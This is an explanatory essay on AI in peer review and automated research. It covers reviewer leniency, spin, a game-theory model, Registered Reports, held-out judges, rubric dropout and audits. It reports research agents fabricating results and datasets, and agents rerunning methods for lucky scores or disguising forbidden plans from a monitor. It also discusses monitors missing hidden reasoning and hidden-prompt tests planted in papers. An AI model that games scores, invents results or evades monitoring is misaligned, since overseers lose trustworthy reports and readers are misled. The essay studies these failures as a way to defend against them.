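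In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers under the ban, telling any model that read them to include two particular phrases in its review. This test flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews, since it can't catch a reviewer who consults a chatbot and then writes the review in their own words. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules.

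### Research systems that review their own work

Some automated research systems go from an idea to a finished manuscript and then review it themselves. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated what happens when such a review alone decides whether a paper is accepted. One agent wrote papers and another scored them from 1 to 10. The simulation accepted papers with an average score of at least 6, and the writing agent revised the rest using the reviews and resubmitted them. After two rounds of revision, the reviewing agent had accepted every machine-written paper.

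Human judges looked at 174 criticisms that rewriting could have addressed and found that the first revision had improved on 81 of them (47%). The other 93 problems were no better, although the average score had risen from 5.79 to 6.09.

A system can also be selective before it writes anything. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two well-known systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both choose which experiments to report using an internal score that favours strong results on the test data, even when the other results are weak. This is p-hacking, although no author is trying to please anyone. An AI auditor given only the finished papers identified flawed research with 51% accuracy, about as well as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Such records are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding,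 Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run.

### Lenient scores

An editor needs scores that separate good papers from bad ones. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers without telling it to be lenient or harsh. It rated nearly all of them 6 or 7 out of 10, whether human reviewers had thought them good or bad. People who wrote their reviews with AI help separated good papers from bad much better than GPT-4o did, though they gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than other reviewers did. They scored good papers about the same as other reviewers.

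GPT-4o is an old model, and it wasn't lenient at every task. When the researchers gave it all the reviews of each paper and asked for a final decision, it accepted 19% of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. An editor therefore can't correct for a model's leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores. Subtraction also wouldn't help with scores of 6 and 7, because they don't show which papers are better.

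Models also differ from one another. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that models gave higher ratings than people did. Among the ICLR reviews it examined, phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 written by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

When scores are this close together, small influences can change a paper's rank. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that changing only a paper's presentation raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10.

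### Novelty

A model can check an equation using only the paper, but it has to know the field to judge whether an idea is new. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that when models listed a paper's weaknesses, they focused on technical validity and largely overlooked novelty. *NovBench* (2026) asked models about novelty directly. It examined two of them closely, and both based their praise almost entirely on the authors' own claims about their contributions, and sometimes exaggerated those claims. An author who claims to be first may therefore get credit for it from a reviewer that hasn't checked.

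*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions taken from real papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated GPT-5.5's question less obvious than the paper's in 82% of 50 cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%. Human experts agreed with one another in 60% of cases, but an expert and a model agreed in as few as 22%. The judging models may have been responding to wording that announces a gap in the literature.

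The same problem could affect funding. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o wasn't.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's ratings of research ideas correlated above 0.35 with human experts' ratings on any dimension. Bedeian's range for agreement between two human referees was 0.19 to 0.54. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but a model may agree with a referee about as well as some referees agree with each other. However, if an editor averages the ratings of three referees with different tastes, their errors will partly cancel out, whereas three copies of one model will mostly make the same error.

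### Machine-written papers

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers favour machine-written papers. They matched 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with machine-written papers on the same topics. The AI reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. For the 15 pairs in which it most strongly preferred the machine-written paper, human judges chose the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33%. The AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong on those pairs, so they don't show how people would have judged all 100.

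Writing style seems to explain part of the preference. When a model polished 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The AI reviewer also kept rejecting a few human papers through five revisions, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024. The papers it scored low were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk and the limits of a method.

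A more serious problem is that nobody had run the experiments in the machine-written papers. To save time, the agent predicted the results and wrote them up. The AI reviewer accepted 78 of 100 papers with invented results, which would be worrying even if it had no preference for a machine's style. A human referee who saw only the manuscript might also have missed that the results were invented.

Sharma and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate which papers and reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 contained AI-written text. AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points that looks like favouritism toward AI-assisted papers.

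But AI-assisted papers were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers whoever wrote them. This alone could produce the gap. Suppose these reviewers add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to good ones. If 60% of AI-assisted papers and 30% of human papers are weak, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.3 points on average and the human papers 0.15, even though no reviewer considers who wrote them.

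To deal with this, the researchers compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper. The extra score fell from 0.38 to 0.10 points (p = 0.058). They then set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and repeated the comparison within four quality groups. None of the differences was significant, and one was slightly negative. The top group had only 29 AI-assisted papers, so there could still be some favouritism in that group.

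The two studies don't contradict each other. In one, a model wrote the whole paper and another model decided its score. In the other, most authors and reviewers had only some help from a model, and a person could overrule it. Together, the results suggest that favouritism is a risk when a model judges alone, but that at real conferences it has so far been small compared with leniency.

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, on tasks other than peer review, in which models tended to prefer their own responses to those of people or other models. This preference matters most for systems that review their own papers, because the same model is then both author and evaluator.

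### Spin

An AI reviewer can also accept an abstract's claims as written. *Caught in the Web of Words* tested 22 models on 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from SPIIN, the trial that tested spin on clinicians, and used the same questions. Spin raised the models' rating of the treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points out of 10, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. The effect was larger for every model than it had been for the clinicians.

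Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. On average, the models classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right. But even the models that did this well gave spun abstracts higher ratings when the question didn't mention spin. The easiest remedy, telling the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, also worked best, reducing the shift in ratings to 1.14 points. Telling them which abstracts contained spin reduced it only to 1.94.

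Some of the shift is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract don't always contain the same facts. In one pair, the spun version gave a significant result for women with mildly abnormal tests (p = 0.035), while the other gave the result for all the women (p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 after reading the spun version and 3 after reading the other. Anyone who trusted the spun version would have been fairly optimistic. The clinicians seem to have trusted such abstracts less, since they rated the trials described in them as less rigorous.

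These models are now obsolete. In a newer study, Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether models can help detect spin, not how much spin sways them, so their results don't show how large the effect is today. Until someone repeats the experiment, it makes sense to have a model compare the abstract with the primary outcome before asking for its opinion of the paper.

### Useful comments, unreliable scores

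Despite these biases, many researchers like AI reviews. The 5,834 responses to the AAAI organisers' survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI's largest advantage was in finding technical errors, but its reviews were also more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised problems a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

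Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. This may be because they found the comments helpful, but a review without a score is also easier to like than one that might get the paper rejected.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons at medical journals, with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

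These results are compatible with the biases, because finding problems is a different task from deciding how much they matter. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which agents fabricated papers without running experiments. Some AI reviewers raised concerns about the papers' integrity but still scored them high enough for acceptance. An editor who sorted the papers by score would have missed those concerns. An AI review is therefore more useful as a list of objections for a person to check than as a verdict.

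### How authors and reviewers can reinforce each other

If AI reviewers reward some papers for the wrong reasons, authors will probably adapt, which may change how reviewers work. Liu and colleagues study this with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually switch to strategies that benefit them more.

The model has two populations, authors and reviewers. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers choose between careful assessment, which checks the important claims, and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check. Both people and machines can use any of these four strategies. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxy assessment.

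An author's payoff is the value of a publication times the chance of acceptance, minus the cost of the research. The gain from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory research is:

authors' gain = α + βy

Here α is the gain when every review is careful, and β is how much the gain grows when proxy reviews replace them all. For example, a publication might be worth 1, and acceptance-oriented research might cost 0.1 less than exploratory research. Careful reviewers might accept 30% of acceptance-oriented research and 70% of exploratory research, while proxy reviewers accept 60% and 40%. The gain is then 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.3 with only careful reviews and 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 with only proxy reviews, so α = −0.3 and β = 0.6. The gain is zero when the share of proxy reviews, y, is −α/β = 0.5. Above that share, acceptance-oriented research has the higher payoff.

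Reviewers weigh the time they save against the credit or satisfaction they get from being right:

reviewers' gain from proxy assessment = γ + κx

Suppose γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.5. If all authors do exploratory research, careful assessment is worth the effort. But acceptance-oriented papers take less work to produce, so as more authors write them, reviewers have more to read and shortcuts save more time. The gain from shortcuts is zero when the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research is x = −γ/κ = 0.4. Above 40%, reviewers prefer shortcuts.

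| Acceptance-oriented authors | Proxy reviews | Authors' gain | Reviewers' gain | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | −0.12 | −0.10 | Both shares fall towards zero |
| 70% | 80% | +0.18 | +0.15 | Both shares rise towards 100% |
| 70% | 20% | −0.18 | +0.15 | Depends on who changes faster |

There are two stable states because each group's habit makes the other's the better choice. When nearly all authors explore and nearly all reviewers assess carefully, an author who switches loses about 0.3 and a reviewer about 0.2, so neither change spreads. When nearly everyone does the opposite, an author who returns to exploratory research or a reviewer who returns to careful assessment loses about 0.3. They might all prefer the first state, but nobody gains by moving first. The community is also in balance when 40% of authors and half of the reviews have switched away from the first state,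 since neither group then gains by switching, but a small change can send it to either stable state.

In the third row, authors are moving towards exploratory research while reviewers are moving towards shortcuts. In the equations, the community reaches the careful state if both groups adjust at the same rate. If reviewers adjust four times as fast, proxy reviews pass the halfway mark before enough authors have switched, and the community ends up in the other state.

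The number of publications may not show which state a field is in. In Liu and colleagues' example, the two states produce equally many accepted papers, but the accepted work is worth 40% less in the proxy state. That loss follows from their assumption that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one. When they set the value at 120% instead, the proxy state was better.

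The model illustrates a mechanism and isn't meant as a forecast. The numbers here are illustrative, as in the paper, and two stable states exist only if both gains change sign as the shares rise. There is some evidence that reviewers respond to workload. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and reviewers who broke its rules on AI often cited work pressure. But we don't know how much of that growth came from acceptance-oriented research, and β is just as uncertain.

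AI could also weaken the cycle. If a system like AAAI's makes careful checking almost as easy as a quick look, reviewers save little effort by taking shortcuts, however many papers they receive. With the authors' payoffs above, only the careful state would then be stable.

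## Setting up review so that correct work is rewarded

In the model by Liu and colleagues, authors and reviewers can get stuck in habits that neither group would choose, so telling them to do better work may not change much. Changing the rewards helps more. A journal or an AI developer can decide earlier, make the evaluator harder to predict, look at more than the finished paper, or give separate credit for admitting a problem.

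### Deciding before the results are known

In a Registered Report, the journal accepts a study before anyone knows what it found, so the authors have little reason to search for a significant result. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data. If the referees approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Authors can still add unplanned analyses. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

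Ordinary preregistration is weaker. The authors post a plan online, but the journal decides after seeing the results.

The best-known evidence comes from Scheel and colleagues (2021), who compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 56% of the primary outcomes in the Registered Reports were negative, compared with 4% in the ordinary articles.

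The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. Even if every hypothesis were true and authors published every result, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would give only 80% positive results. We would expect a rate of 44% if about half the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 5% = 44%).

The format may not explain the whole gap. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preregistration in practice* that Scheel's ordinary articles were a random sample of papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis", not matched by topic to the Registered Reports. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat other people's experiments, as a large cancer biology project did. A repeat of a doubtful finding will fail more often than the first test of an obvious idea.

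*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) addressed the first problem by matching each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary articles. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. But nobody can match articles on how confident the researchers were beforehand, and O'Mahony leaves the cause open.

Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. This suggests that the journal's promise to publish regardless of the results matters more than the plan. However, the preregistered studies also had larger samples, which detect more real effects, and this could have hidden a fall in false positives.

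Research on psychic abilities offers a useful check, because if nobody has such abilities, about 5% of honest tests should be significant. *Registered reports*, a 2019 analysis of psychic research, found that 8.4% of 131 tests in early Registered Reports were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in ordinary papers.

*Study preregistration* examined a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit, where researchers posted plans without any promise of publication. Of 100 preregistered hypotheses, 16% had significant results, compared with 46.6% in studies without preregistration. The 16% is still clearly above the 5% expected by chance. One possible reason is that only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results, and researchers may have been slower to post disappointing ones.

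*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, though some researchers worry that fixed plans make papers dull.

Nearly all of this evidence is observational. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* found only five randomised experiments among 105 studies of measures to make research more reproducible.

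The main drawback is that authors have to wait for a review before they can start. Later changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval, so the format is a poor fit for exploratory work. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) review the early evidence and find it favourable, but they say the format won't solve every problem of irreproducibility. Authors can still tailor the plan to the method their referees like best. That does less harm than tailoring the results, since the referees don't know which answer the method will give.

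### Freezing an AI agent's method

AI agents can also commit to their reasons and methods before they have results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system developed through an Anthropic research programme. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as sycophancy and deception out of small models. Before training anything, the agent writes a short paper that gives its reasons, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system freezes this text and later posts it word for word with the score, so the agent can't invent a better rationale afterwards.

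A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checks that the code follows the rules, for instance that it doesn't use any test data. Another monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different from what the paper describes. If the agent edits the code, the new version needs new approval.

This is closer to preregistration than to a Registered Report, because the score still decides which method ranks first. Even with each paper frozen, someone can still pick the method with the luckiest score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result for each fault is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

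The size of the bias depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, so the winner will look about 8 points better than it is. Real methods differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller, but it arises even if all 150 papers are honest.

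The same caution applies to the comparison with human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which the researchers suggested methods. But the researchers submitted only 30 ideas in total and couldn't refine them after seeing a score.

Writing the papers is cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training. Reading them is harder, because the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check.

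### Blinding and citation requests

In double-blind review, authors and referees don't know each other's names. Hiding the authors' names stops them from benefiting from their reputation. At a 2017 computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had each paper reviewed both by people who could see the authors' names and by people who couldn't. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies.

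Hiding the reviewer's identity from authors makes it harder for them to write for a particular person. This may be why, in Barnett's open reviews, citing the reviewer was associated with approval only once the authors knew who the reviewer was.

Blinding takes little effort, but it fails easily. Authors post drafts online, and in a small field the topic may be enough to identify them. A referee who asks for five citations to one person's work has more or less identified himself. Anonymity can also protect a referee who makes such requests, because the authors can't complain about him by name.

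The editor knows who the referee is and can read the citation requests before the authors do. Software could flag any report that cites the referee's own work. In Barnett's collection, that would have flagged about 6% of reports for the editor to check closely. If the referee has identified a real gap, the editor can pass the request on. If the referee gives no reason, the editor can ask for one or tell the authors they may ignore the request. This won't catch a referee who promotes a friend's work, and it doesn't help when the editor is the one requesting citations.

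### Judges that play no part in training

For a model, the equivalent of an unknown referee is a held-out judge, an evaluator whose verdict is not used in training or in selecting the work. Chen's agents could see their scores on three to five standard tests, or benchmarks. Another benchmark was hidden from them; their instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data.

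For all ten faults, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. When the agents had only one visible benchmark, their improvements did not carry over. A developer should therefore use several different tests in training and keep another hidden.

A held-out judge is no longer held out once someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further testing, so they needed another test for the final result. They chose Petri, in which one model invents situations that might bring out the fault and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every fault. However, one Claude model ran and scored the conversations, and another had designed the methods, so the two models may share some blind spots.

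In a separate experiment, an agent worked directly on raising the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was targeting this score, the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results.

A test can also be too imprecise to catch a loss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. These tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Someone who read only that the methods passed might think the models had lost nothing.

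### Dropping criteria at random

A developer who trains against a rubric can also make the rubric less predictable. If a rubric always rewards answers for being "well organised", a model may learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. When "well organised" is among the criteria removed, the summary earns nothing. An answer that is better in many respects will usually still score higher, whichever criteria remain.

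All the answers to one prompt must be scored on the same criteria, or their scores wouldn't be comparable. The grader still marks every criterion in a single call, and the program ignores some of the marks, so the method takes almost no extra compute.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the effect of random removal. If three criteria reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raised that chance to 50% and improved the results further.

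They trained small Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to separate test questions. The table shows the scores Claude gave the largest of the Qwen3 models.

| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, highest score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average for steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
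| Science, highest score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average for steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The score on the science questions fell 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, each measured from its peak. At that 50% setting, the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions.

Stopping the science run without dropout at around step 200 would have helped more than dropout did. The run had reached 67.5 by then, about 10 points above what the runs with dropout averaged later on. But the training grader's scores don't show that peak, so finding it requires occasional checks by a better judge, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as the training grader. Using a stronger grader throughout training also helps, but costs even more. The cheapest sensible combination is probably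 dropout and a weak grader, with occasional checks by a strong judge to decide when to stop.

### Looking behind the manuscript

None of these measures will reveal an experiment the author left out, so the evaluator needs to see more than the paper. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides this work into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from it, and checking the data the analysis starts from.

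Shared files are often not enough to repeat an analysis. Obels and colleagues (2020) could reproduce the main results of only 21 of the 36 psychology articles they examined that shared both data and code. These were Registered Reports, whose authors had already accepted more scrutiny than most. When an analysis can't be reproduced, nobody can check the result without the authors' help. The result may still be correct, because a missing file or a new software version can also cause the failure.

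Automated research systems should do better, because they can record every step. Luo and colleagues published a new version of their audit in October 2026. With the manuscript alone, the AI auditor was still hardly better than guessing (53.7% accuracy), but with the logs and code its accuracy was now 81.5%.

A test by Luo and colleagues shows why the records matter. They secretly made a fifth of the labels in a dataset wrong, so that an honest method could get no more than about 80% right. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of these runs. It had used a reduced or invented dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't say so, which means someone who read only the paper could have missed this.

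An accuracy of 81.5% is still less useful than it sounds, because half of the examples in the audit were flawed. Together with the published F1 score of 0.81, it implies that the auditor caught about 79% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound ones. If only 10 in 100 submissions are flawed, the auditor will flag about 8 of those and 14 of the 90 sound ones. Nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, so somebody has to check each one.

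Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the flaws themselves and told the auditor what kind of flaw to look for, so the auditor may do worse on problems nobody has thought of. The labels used to score an auditor can also be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested auditors on 150 correct pieces of scientific code and 81 labeled defective, but warns that some of the 81 may be correct code that a faulty benchmark rejects.

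Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the full record of every agent's work, including its reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its fault.

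The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. The agents and the monitor were the same model, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

Full records also take up storage and may contain private data or a company's trade secrets, and people need time to examine them. A journal might therefore want to audit only a sample of papers. In Liu and colleagues' model, a small sample may not be enough. With the payoffs from the previous section, suppose all ordinary reviews rely on shortcuts but a share *a* of papers gets a careful audit. The authors' gain from acceptance-oriented research is then:

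−0.3 + 0.6 × (1 − *a*)

This becomes negative only if the journal audits more than half of its papers. In Liu and colleagues' own example, the threshold was 75%. A field where most people still work carefully needs fewer audits, because the audits only have to keep them working that way. The model treats a failed audit as an ordinary rejection. If authors who failed an audit lost more than that one publication, fewer audits would be enough.

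### Rewarding an honest account

Audits take a lot of work partly because authors and models have no reason to point out their own shortcuts. Suppose a grader gives a model 1 point if its program passes some tests, and the model passes by writing the expected answers into the program. If admitting this lowers the score to 0, training will discourage the model from admitting it.

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way around this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. They trained GPT-5 Thinking to add a confession after its answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions. A separate reward depends only on whether the confession is honest, and the confession doesn't affect the score for the answer. In the example, the model keeps its first point whatever it says in the confession, and gets a second point only if it admits the shortcut.

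The model often confessed to things its answer had hidden, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. But the answer is still rewarded, so this part of the training doesn't discourage the shortcut itself. The method also can't reveal mistakes the model hasn't noticed, and it relies on the truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie. If the grader can't tell which confessions are accurate, a model could learn to admit small faults and hide large ones.

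Rewards for human authors have often gone to easily visible signs of honesty. The Center for Open Science, which promotes open research, once paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a preregistered study, and some journals give such papers a badge. The preregistered studies in van den Akker's comparison had all earned the payment or a badge. They included an explanation of how the sample size was chosen more often than the non-preregistered studies did, but their share of positive results was no lower.

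It is better to reward authors for what they disclose. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an AI-written paper on a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. The method failed, so the system investigated and reported why. The paper was borderline, but the 2025 Agents4Science conference accepted it after correctness checks and a code audit. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions. One paper doesn't show that honesty is generally rewarded, but it does show that evaluators need a way to check that the authors did the work properly before they can reward a failure.

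A journal could ask authors to list every departure from their plan and every analysis they dropped, and have referees judge the list only for completeness. This would take the authors perhaps an hour. Referees might still think less of a paper with a long list, so the editor would have to tell them not to, and overrule those who do.

### A procedure for a reviewer with one day

A single reviewer can't change a journal's rules, but can apply much of this to one paper in about eight hours.

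1. **Judge the design first (1 hour).** Read the question, the methods and any registered plan before the abstract or the results. Write down the primary outcome, what result would support the main claim, and whether the study is good enough to publish if it finds nothing.
2. **Compare the paper with the plan (1 hour).** Look for changed outcomes, missing patients and unreported measurements. If there is no plan, use the methods section instead.
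3. **Check the claims (1 hour).** Compare the last sentence of the abstract with the result for the primary outcome. Then open the two or three sources that the argument depends on most.
4. **Reproduce the main result (3 hours).** Run the authors' code on their data. If it doesn't work within an hour, ask the editor to get the missing files and recalculate one important figure by hand. If it does work, change the one choice that seems most likely to matter, such as an exclusion rule, and see whether the result survives.
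5. **Look at the records (1 hour).** If an AI agent did the analysis, ask for the original request, the number of runs and the logs. Search them for discarded results and for data that the agent sampled or made up. A language model can do the searching, but check every problem it reports.
6. **Write the report (1 hour).** Keep the verdict on whether the work is correct separate from the verdict on whether it is interesting, and compare both with the notes from step 1. Give a reason for every citation you ask for, especially if it is your own. If the authors have disclosed a problem themselves, say that this counts in their favour.

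If the authors share no data, code or logs, steps 4 and 5 will take only a few minutes. The reviewer should then state in the report that nobody has checked the analysis, and can spend the time saved on the plan and the claims.
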